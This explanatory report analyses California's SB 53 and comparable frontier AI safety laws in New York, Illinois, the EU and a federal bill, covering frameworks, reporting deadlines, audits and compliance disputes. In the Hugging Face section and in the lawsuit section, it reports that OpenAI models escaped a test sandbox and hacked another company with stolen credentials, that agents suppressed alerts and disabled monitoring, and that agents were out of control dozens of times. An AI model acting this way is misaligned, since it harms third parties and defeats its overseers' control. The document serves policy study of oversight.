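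The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

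### What the framework must describe

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights. It must also cover risks from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

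The law specifies which topics a company's framework must cover, but not how much the company must promise on each. On outside assessment, for example, one company could promise that two independent laboratories will test every model for a month before release, while another could write that it consults outside experts where appropriate. The text doesn't clearly rule out the second commitment. Similarly, a company has to define its thresholds, but it may choose the level and doesn't have to use numbers.

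| Duty of a large developer | What the law fixes | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Ten subjects | How precise or demanding each promise is |
| Review | At least once a year | Whether an update is appropriate |
| Material change | New text and a justification within 30 days | What to change, and why |
| Transparency report | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | Which risk assessments its framework calls for |
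| Risk from internal use | A summary of any assessment every three months | Another "reasonable schedule", if it notifies the state in writing |
| Critical safety incident | A report within 15 days of discovery | The first judgement of whether an incident qualifies |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours | The first judgement of whether the danger is imminent |

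The duty to publish a transparency report is the easiest for an outsider to check, because anyone can see when a company releases a model. In the report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include all this in a system card. xAI released Grok 4 without any such document, and a large developer that did the same with a frontier model now would break the law.

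The other deadlines are weaker. A company must review its framework every year, but it doesn't have to publish the review or even announce that it took place. It can also change the framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the new text. During that time, the public may be relying on promises the company has already dropped, and the law leaves unclear which version binds the company.

A company can replace the three-month schedule for sending summaries about its internal models with a yearly one if that is "reasonable". The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. They are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't see what a summary contains or whether the company sent one.

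### Redactions, penalties and whistleblowers

A company may redact its published documents to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, which keeps it available for a later investigation.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially misleading statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Anthropic spends $1 million on computing and infrastructure about every half hour, at the rate it reported to investors. It is unclear from the text whether a promised safeguard that was off for 30 days would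 count as one violation or 30, so the total penalty could be larger.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. By contrast, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says the law trusts companies to design their own practices but empowers government bodies to verify their claims. ARI seems right about the frameworks. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law assigns no agency to audit whether companies follow their frameworks.

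This makes whistleblowers especially important. The law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on any investigation. An engineer who happens to notice that a promised filter is off might not qualify for these protections, but could still rely on California's older whistleblower law.

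The Attorney General will also need technical staff to judge what whistleblowers report. In late 2025 he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), by the law firm Jenner & Block.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

SB 53 makes a company's pledges in its framework legally enforceable, but a vague pledge may still commit the company to very little. Suppose two large developers each test a model for biological risks in January and not again until June. The first promised in its framework to test every three months, so it has broken the law and risks a fine. The second promised to test "regularly", so it probably hasn't broken the law.

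A precise promise binds a company only until the company changes it, which limits this argument. If the first developer had realised in March that it would miss the next test, it could have rewritten its framework to allow six months between tests. It would have had to publish a justification, but the law doesn't require a good one. A company is therefore most at risk when it breaks a promise without noticing.

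The argument also assumes that a vague framework is lawful. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation, and nobody has yet settled the question. A framework that ignored one of the ten subjects would plainly not comply, but one that covered all ten in general terms might. The Carnegie report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still faces in implementing the law. The law does not expressly authorize any agency to set a minimum level of detail, so setting one would probably require a court case or an amendment.

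A third assumption is that the penalty is large enough to influence what companies write. A company has little reason to rewrite its safety policy to avoid a fine equal to half an hour of its computing costs. A lawsuit could do more harm by exposing internal emails and worrying investors. But a penalty too small to make companies write vaguely would also do little to make them keep precise promises. Higher fines would strengthen both effects. A better remedy would be to require some precision from every company, such as a measurable condition for each threshold and a maximum interval between tests.

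There is little evidence that companies have become vaguer because of SB 53. xAI weakened its promise of outside red-teaming in August 2025, before Newsom signed the bill. Stelling and colleagues reported weaker commitments at several companies before the law took effect. Some companies may have been preparing for it, but competition could also explain the changes. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment two months after the law took effect, but that commitment was in a voluntary policy that Anthropic keeps separate from the framework it wrote for the law.

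### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks, over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project argued that the model's "High" cybersecurity rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

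OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had set out its interpretation in the system card published with the model, and was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording wasn't ambiguous.

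Even on OpenAI's reading, compliance was hard to check. The company had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its model had this ability, because an earlier, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The case partly supports the argument about vagueness. The allegation was possible because OpenAI had classified the model precisely, and OpenAI could defend itself because the clause was unclear. The company could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework before the release and publishing its reasons, as SB 53 allows. Instead, it presented its reading as a clarification. The duty to publish and justify changes will achieve much less if companies can clarify a promise just as it is about to apply.

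A sincere misreading might not excuse OpenAI. SB 53 protects reasonable, good-faith statements, which could cover the company's claim that it had complied, but it doesn't protect a failure to follow the framework. No court has tested this distinction, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. As of late November 2026, no fine under SB 53 was publicly known.

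Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. He said this made the alleged breach "especially embarrassing."

### Anthropic's two documents

To prepare for SB 53, xAI revised its existing framework, while Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy.

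Keeping the Roadmap separate from the compliance framework could reduce the harm from any incentive to be vague. Anthropic can put its legal duties in the framework and still set ambitious goals in the Roadmap, where missing a date doesn't in itself break the law. This holds whether Anthropic calls its targets "goals" or commitments, as long as the framework doesn't incorporate the Roadmap.

However, the state may be unable to enforce the most informative promises. Readers also have to compare two documents to learn whether a particular safeguard is legally required. A company could advertise the more ambitious policy while arguing that it is legally bound only by the modest one.

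A court might not fully accept the separation. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, whatever the company calls them, so the Attorney General could argue that a voluntary policy is a framework too. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer tells the public about its catastrophic risks. Anthropic could therefore break the law by publishing a Risk Report that it knew to be materially false, even though SB 53 doesn't require Risk Reports.

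### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in an internal service, moved through OpenAI's network to a machine with internet access and used stolen credentials. Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI had linked it to the test.

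OpenAI disclosed the attack, but the state said it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights without authorisation, resulting in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
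- a loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

KQED writes that the law covers only incidents with deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's text is somewhat broader, because deception of the developer can qualify without any injury and the exception covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exception might not apply. But exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously deception, so the state's conclusion is defensible. This still leaves a serious gap, since a developer's models can attack another company without the developer having to report it under this law.

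A later discovery seems closer to the fourth definition. In early October, OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this through deception, and not during a test for such behavior, the incident may have been reportable. The public can't tell whether OpenAI reported it to the state, because those reports are confidential too.

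OpenAI itself asked for a stronger law in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would address the attack much more directly than SB 53 does. But developers should also have to report what they find, or the state could still learn about a similar incident only if the company or its victim chose to disclose it.

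### The Attorney General's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and failed to follow its own internal policies. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

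Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He accuses the company of responding with little more than public information and redacted documents. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). As of November, no court had ruled on the claims.

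The older laws give Bonta remedies that SB 53 doesn't. He wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. He is also seeking fines, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to match the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

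The suit also suggests that a company's safety promises may have legal force without SB 53. If Bonta wins on his claim that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, developers could be liable for public statements outside their frameworks. SB 53 would still make some cases simpler, because the Attorney General would only have to show that the company didn't follow its framework, not that its statements misled anyone.

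Other groups can also sue under the older Unfair Competition Law. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other organisations ask for court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The groups couldn't have sued for SB 53's penalties, which only the Attorney General can recover.

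### What is due on 1 January 2027

SB 53 sets deadlines for the state as well as for companies. Three reports are due from the beginning of 2027 and every year after that:

- The Office of Emergency Services must report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed.
- The Attorney General must report on the disclosures he has reviewed from whistleblowers at AI companies.
- The Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

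A plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, is due on the same date if the state has funded the work.

The first two reports will contain only anonymous, combined information. If the Office of Emergency Services reports no incidents, readers won't know whether the year was safe, the definition was too narrow or companies failed to report. The office could make the figure more useful by also publishing how many reports it received and how many it rejected because they fell outside the definition. The Hugging Face attack might then be counted among the rejected reports.

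### What California gave up

SB 53 followed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener also wrote and Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of large models to meet safety and testing requirements, be able to shut their models down, and hire an independent auditor every year. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a company may release a dangerous model if its framework allows the release and the company is honest about the risk.

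The audit requirement is the greatest loss for anyone who wants to check a company's pledges. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have asked how the company interpreted its cybersecurity rule, and might have found the weaknesses in its test environment. The ban on unreasonable risk would have been harder to apply, because "unreasonable" is vague. But it would have bound every covered developer, so a company couldn't have escaped it by promising less.

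In his veto message, quoted by KQED, Newsom warned that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" by focusing only on the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 also begins with a threshold for computing power, so it only partly answers his objection. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the state weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied. According to ARI, Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough". Wiener told KQED after the Hugging Face attack that he still thought the law was strong, but in September he said Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

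### Flexible promises and fixed definitions

SB 53 leaves companies most of their flexibility in how they manage risk, since they write their own frameworks and can revise them at any time. Its main drawback is how it treats small, honest failures. If the framework a large developer published under the law set a deadline for tests, and the company admitted finishing them three days late, as Anthropic did in 2024 under its voluntary policy, it would be admitting a violation. The fine would probably be small, if the Attorney General sought one at all, but lawyers could reasonably advise the company to leave exact intervals out of the next version.

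The definitions are much harder to change. Developers may find ways to train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, and a company with modest revenues may own such a model. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General revise the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. The department doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, though the Hugging Face attack showed that this definition needs attention most urgently.

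In return, the public gets a framework from every large developer, and a company can no longer withdraw its framework. Several companies that signed the Seoul commitments never published one and faced no penalty. SB 53 lets a developer promise very little, but it bars the developer from claiming to have kept a promise that it knows it broke. This ban on misleading statements may prove even more valuable than the publication requirement, because it applies to companies with vague frameworks as well as those with precise ones.

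## Reporting and audit calendars in other laws

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. New York will require a report within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, although it copied most of California's definitions. Illinois has added a yearly audit, and the European Union has a separate timetable and larger fines.

Each deadline needs a trigger. A calendar trigger is a date or a fixed interval, such as the end of every quarter. An event trigger is an occurrence, such as the release of a model, a dangerous test result or an incident.

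### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amendment that gave it its final form in March 2026. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that the version the legislature first passed would have prohibited developers from releasing models they had determined posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The final text has no such ban. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* links the weaker requirements to pressure from the technology industry.

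What remains, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows SB 53's rules on frameworks, including the yearly review and the 30-day limit for justifying material changes. But New York made three changes that should make vague or late reporting harder:

- A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law. The office might therefore be able to set a minimum level of detail, which no California agency has express power to do.
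- A company that wants to report on its internal models less often than every three months needs the office's agreement. In California it only has to notify the state.
- The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore can't gain time by putting off its formal decision.

New York's shorter deadline applies only to incidents that its law covers. The state kept California's four definitions of an incident, under which theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. If New York interprets them as California did, neither law would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

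New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a model changes owners. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not safety. Outsiders will benefit mainly from the public list of companies that have filed, since a company on that list can hardly argue later that the law doesn't apply to it.

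### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's independent yearly audit a significant step beyond the California and New York laws.

The law takes effect in two stages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Disclosure statements and whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start a year later. A summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, puts incident reporting in the first stage, with the same 72-hour and 24-hour limits as New York. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that before passing the bill, lawmakers moved a 2027 date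 to 2028 and clarified the auditors' qualifications and the audit's contents. The extra year is reasonable because no American state has required such an audit before.

A company that becomes a large developer after that date gets 90 days before the audit duty applies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Once it has the audit report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

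The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's framework requirements. This gives the public a dated outside assessment, which SB 53 does not provide for. The assessment will be only as informative as the framework, however, because an auditor will find it hard to fail a company on a vague promise.

### The European timetable

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

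A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Under the Code, it then has four weeks to finish its framework, and it must finish at least two weeks before it releases the model. It reviews the framework every 12 months, or earlier if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. The developer also gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time of release, though it can sometimes deliver the full version up to 15 business days late. It must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or the developer will release a more capable one within a month.

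The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Developers have more time to report a death than a breach, probably because other companies can still protect themselves from an attack in progress, while the cause of a death may take longer to establish. The theft of model weights counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, unlike in New York.

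The Code also requires developers that sort risks into tiers to estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier their existing models have reached. The public may not see these forecasts, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, so a company that misses a date in the Code isn't automatically fined, but it does weaken its easiest way of showing that it complies with the Act.

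### The federal bill

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required audits every six months, and most of its rules for frontier developers would have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does.

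The sponsors then split the draft and in July introduced its rules on catastrophic risk as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). This version cut the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also dropped the requirement of death or injury for unauthorised access to weights and for loss of control. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably be reportable under this version, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

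The bill defines a "large" developer as one with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, so it would cover well-funded start-ups that SB 53's revenue threshold misses. These developers would need a framework and a yearly compliance audit. A "very large" developer, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This verifier would judge both whether the company had followed its own framework and whether its safeguards were adequate, and would report at least every six months.

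The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would directly address the problem of vague ones. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. A promised safeguard that was off for 30 days could therefore lead to penalties of up to $30 million. SB 53 leaves open whether each day counts separately.

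The bill sets a date by which a developer must hire its auditor and gives the developer 30 days to publish the finished report, but it sets no deadline for finishing the audit. An auditor hired in March could therefore report in May or the following January.

### OpenAI's blueprint

On 2 June, OpenAI published a plan for a federal law. It proposed yearly audits, published frameworks, incident reports and a mandatory test of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would run the test but couldn't block a release.

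Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the plan provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She found that it set no frequency for transparency reports and no deadline for incident reports. She also warned that settling the definition of an incident could take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of the incidents that companies must report was still not settled.

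Khan's most serious objection is to the one deadline OpenAI did want, which would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI failed to finish its test within a period set by law. The requirement would be weakest when CAISI had the most work. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. That seems clearly better, since a deadline that expires in the developer's favour also gives it a reason to cooperate slowly.

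OpenAI again called for mandatory national rules in September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

### The fight over state laws

Both the June draft and the July bill proposed to preempt, or override, some state laws. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. The July bill would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of this clause.

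Supporters of federal preemption want companies to follow one set of rules. In a debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent rules are particularly costly for smaller businesses. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption made it harmful overall.

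Khan is concerned that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, neither will protect the public in the meantime. The dates in the July bill show how long that gap could last. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the rules for licensing verifiers would be due in late August. If the first suitable verifier got its licence six months later, very large developers would have until about March 2029 to hire one, and the first verification reports might not arrive until that September. Frameworks and compliance audits would start sooner, but not until March 2028. Congress could avoid the gap by overriding each state duty only when its federal replacement takes effect.

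As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed the bill. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive, but she did not release the full text (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce the bill again.

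### The dates compared

The table lists the main duties, using the July text for the federal bill.

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Deadline or interval | Recipient | Public or confidential | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Before or at release | The public | Public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
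| New York | Calendar: risks from internal use | 3 months, or another agreed schedule | State office | Confidential | Same |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | State office; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Exempt from public records law | Same |
| New York | Calendar: disclosure statement | 2 years, or sooner after a change | State office | Public list of companies | $1,000 a day |
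| Illinois | Calendar: audit | Yearly from 2028 | The public, emergency agency and Attorney General | Summary and redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU Code | Calendar or doubts about adequacy: framework review | 12 months at most | AI Office | Mostly confidential | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breaking the AI Act |
| EU Code | Release, then calendar: model report | At release, then 6 months for the most capable models | AI Office | Mostly confidential | Same |
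| EU Code | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | AI Office | Confidential | Same |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | Calendar: compliance audit | Yearly | The public, Commerce Department and Attorneys General | Summary and redacted report | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | Calendar: verifier's report | 6 months at most | Commerce Department and the developer | Sent by a secure method | Same |

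### A new model every two months

If a developer released a new model every two months, starting on 1 February, and the law required only a yearly audit at the end of December, the audit would cover six models. By then they would have been in use for between one and eleven months, or six months on average, and newer models would have replaced five of them. An audit every six months would cut the average delay to three months. Neither schedule would warn anyone about a dangerous model before its release.

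A rule triggered only by releases would produce a report on each model the day it came out, but it would leave little time for the work. If a developer released six models a year and outside testers needed six weeks for each, testing would have to start within three weeks of the previous release. The developer would be tempted to copy most of the last report. Under OpenAI's plan, five such developers would send CAISI 30 models a year, so missed deadlines would be likely.

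Release triggers also depend on what counts as a "substantially modified" model. Suppose a company treats a rise of 10 points on a test of dangerous abilities as substantial, and each new version scores 4 points higher than the last. No single update would require a report, but three updates would raise the score by 12 points. The company should therefore compare each version with the last model that had a full report.

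If a company kept its best model for internal use, requirements triggered by release would never apply to that model. In its blueprint, OpenAI acknowledges that tests tied to releases may not give governments enough visibility, and also proposes periodic assessments. The quarterly summaries in New York's law serve the same purpose.

Triggers based on a model's abilities would in theory be best because they are tied directly to the danger, but in practice they lead to disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. Legislators have mostly used computing power instead, which is easier to measure but only loosely related to danger. Incident triggers take effect only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. A 72-hour deadline starts only on discovery, so it would not have exposed Anthropic's filter failure on its contractors' platforms. A yearly audit that tested the filters on every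 platform might have found the fault sooner.

A developer that releases models often needs reports triggered by both releases and calendar dates. The release report should cover what is new about the model, while the calendar limits how long the rest of the company can go without an outside check. Under the federal bill, for example, a verifier would choose how often to report according to the risk, but could never wait more than six months between reports. It could decide to report every two months for a developer that releases often.

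Under the federal bill, a very large developer with this schedule would owe 14 documents a year, not counting incident reports: six release reports, four summaries on internal use, two verification reports, one audit and one registration. A company that spends billions on development can afford to produce these, but there is a greater danger that nobody in government will have time to read them.

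### Documents and audits, but no safety results

None of the three American state laws requires a developer to reach a measured level of safety by a set date. A company could meet every deadline in New York and Illinois with a model that is easier to misuse than its previous one, as long as it followed its framework and described the risks honestly.

The European Code goes further, because its signatories promise not to release a model unless they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. This is a condition on the outcome, but it is triggered by the release. Each company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the Commission's powers.

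The federal bill comes closest to requiring a safety result that outsiders judge. The verifier would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But the definition of acceptable risk has no numerical limit, and a very useful model could pass with a higher risk than a less useful one. Two competent verifiers might also disagree completely about the benefits. Trahan's summary gives no date by which a company must reach the acceptable level.

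The bill does limit how long the government can restrict a model. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90 days. The Secretary could renew the final order only with a new finding, so if the department didn't renew it in time, the restriction would end even if the developer hadn't fixed the problem.

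## Who decides whether a pledge was kept

For most safety pledges today, the company that made the promise also decides whether it kept it. Adding a date and a metric doesn't solve this problem. The federal bill would have a licensed verifier judge the largest developers instead.

One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, for example, is for AI progress to reach double its earlier rate, with automation as a plausible cause of much of the increase. In November 2026 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. The speedup was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a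 la IA* (2026).

Readers could disagree about whether the threshold was crossed, because 1.9 is less than 2 but much of the interval lies above 2. METR also warned that earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the increase look larger. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. But under the policy, only Anthropic's own conclusion counts. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's analysis "in the coming weeks", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

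Six kinds of judge could give a verdict on a pledge. The table lists them roughly from least to most independent.

| Judge | What it can see | Who pays | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Everything | The company | Whatever it chooses |
| Internal audit | Nearly everything | The company | Usually nothing without approval |
| Contracted reviewer | What the contract allows | Usually the company | What the contract allows |
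| Embedded evaluator | Many internal systems and some or all staff | Donors, in METR's case | Findings, often with redactions |
| Outside watchdog | Public documents | Its own funders | Anything it can support |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | The state | What the law allows |

### Judges inside the company

Self-grading takes little time or money, and the people who set a goal know best what they meant by it. But they can decide what an unclear phrase meant after seeing the result, as OpenAI did with its rule on cybersecurity safeguards.

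In an internal audit, a company's employees check work they didn't do themselves. Anthropic has promised regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. The board gets an update on those reports every quarter. Internal auditors can examine almost any system, but they work for the company, which decides whether outsiders see their findings.

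On 29 September 2026 six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A board committee could strengthen internal audit by letting auditors report a failure to directors instead of to the managers responsible for it. An external auditor could tell the directors whether the company's own staff had missed anything. But a company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty under the accord. The auditor's verdict would also be of little use if it covered only whether the controls worked as the company had designed them.

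### Reviewers under contract

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside compliance review, which checks whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. A company could pass a compliance review with a framework too weak to pass an adequacy review.

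Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of an outside review of whether a company follows its safety framework. In the minimalist version, a Big Four accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts and applies the framework as written. The company announces only that a review took place. In the more ambitious version, the accountants work with an AI evaluation firm every 12 months. They interview staff, read internal reports and turn the framework into a short list of controls to check. The company publishes the overall result and delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas. The comprehensive version adds a public summary and technical evidence such as code and monitoring systems.

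The minimal version is nearly useless to the public, because a company could make the same announcement after failing. The more ambitious version produces a public result at a known interval, and the delay gives the company a reason to care about it. Pairing accountants with evaluation firms also makes sense, because accountants know how to run compliance reviews but have little experience of frontier AI, and the reverse is true of evaluation firms.

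A review may improve conduct before anyone publishes a result. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers.

Anthropic has a separate process for outside review of its Risk Reports, but it must use the process only if two conditions hold:

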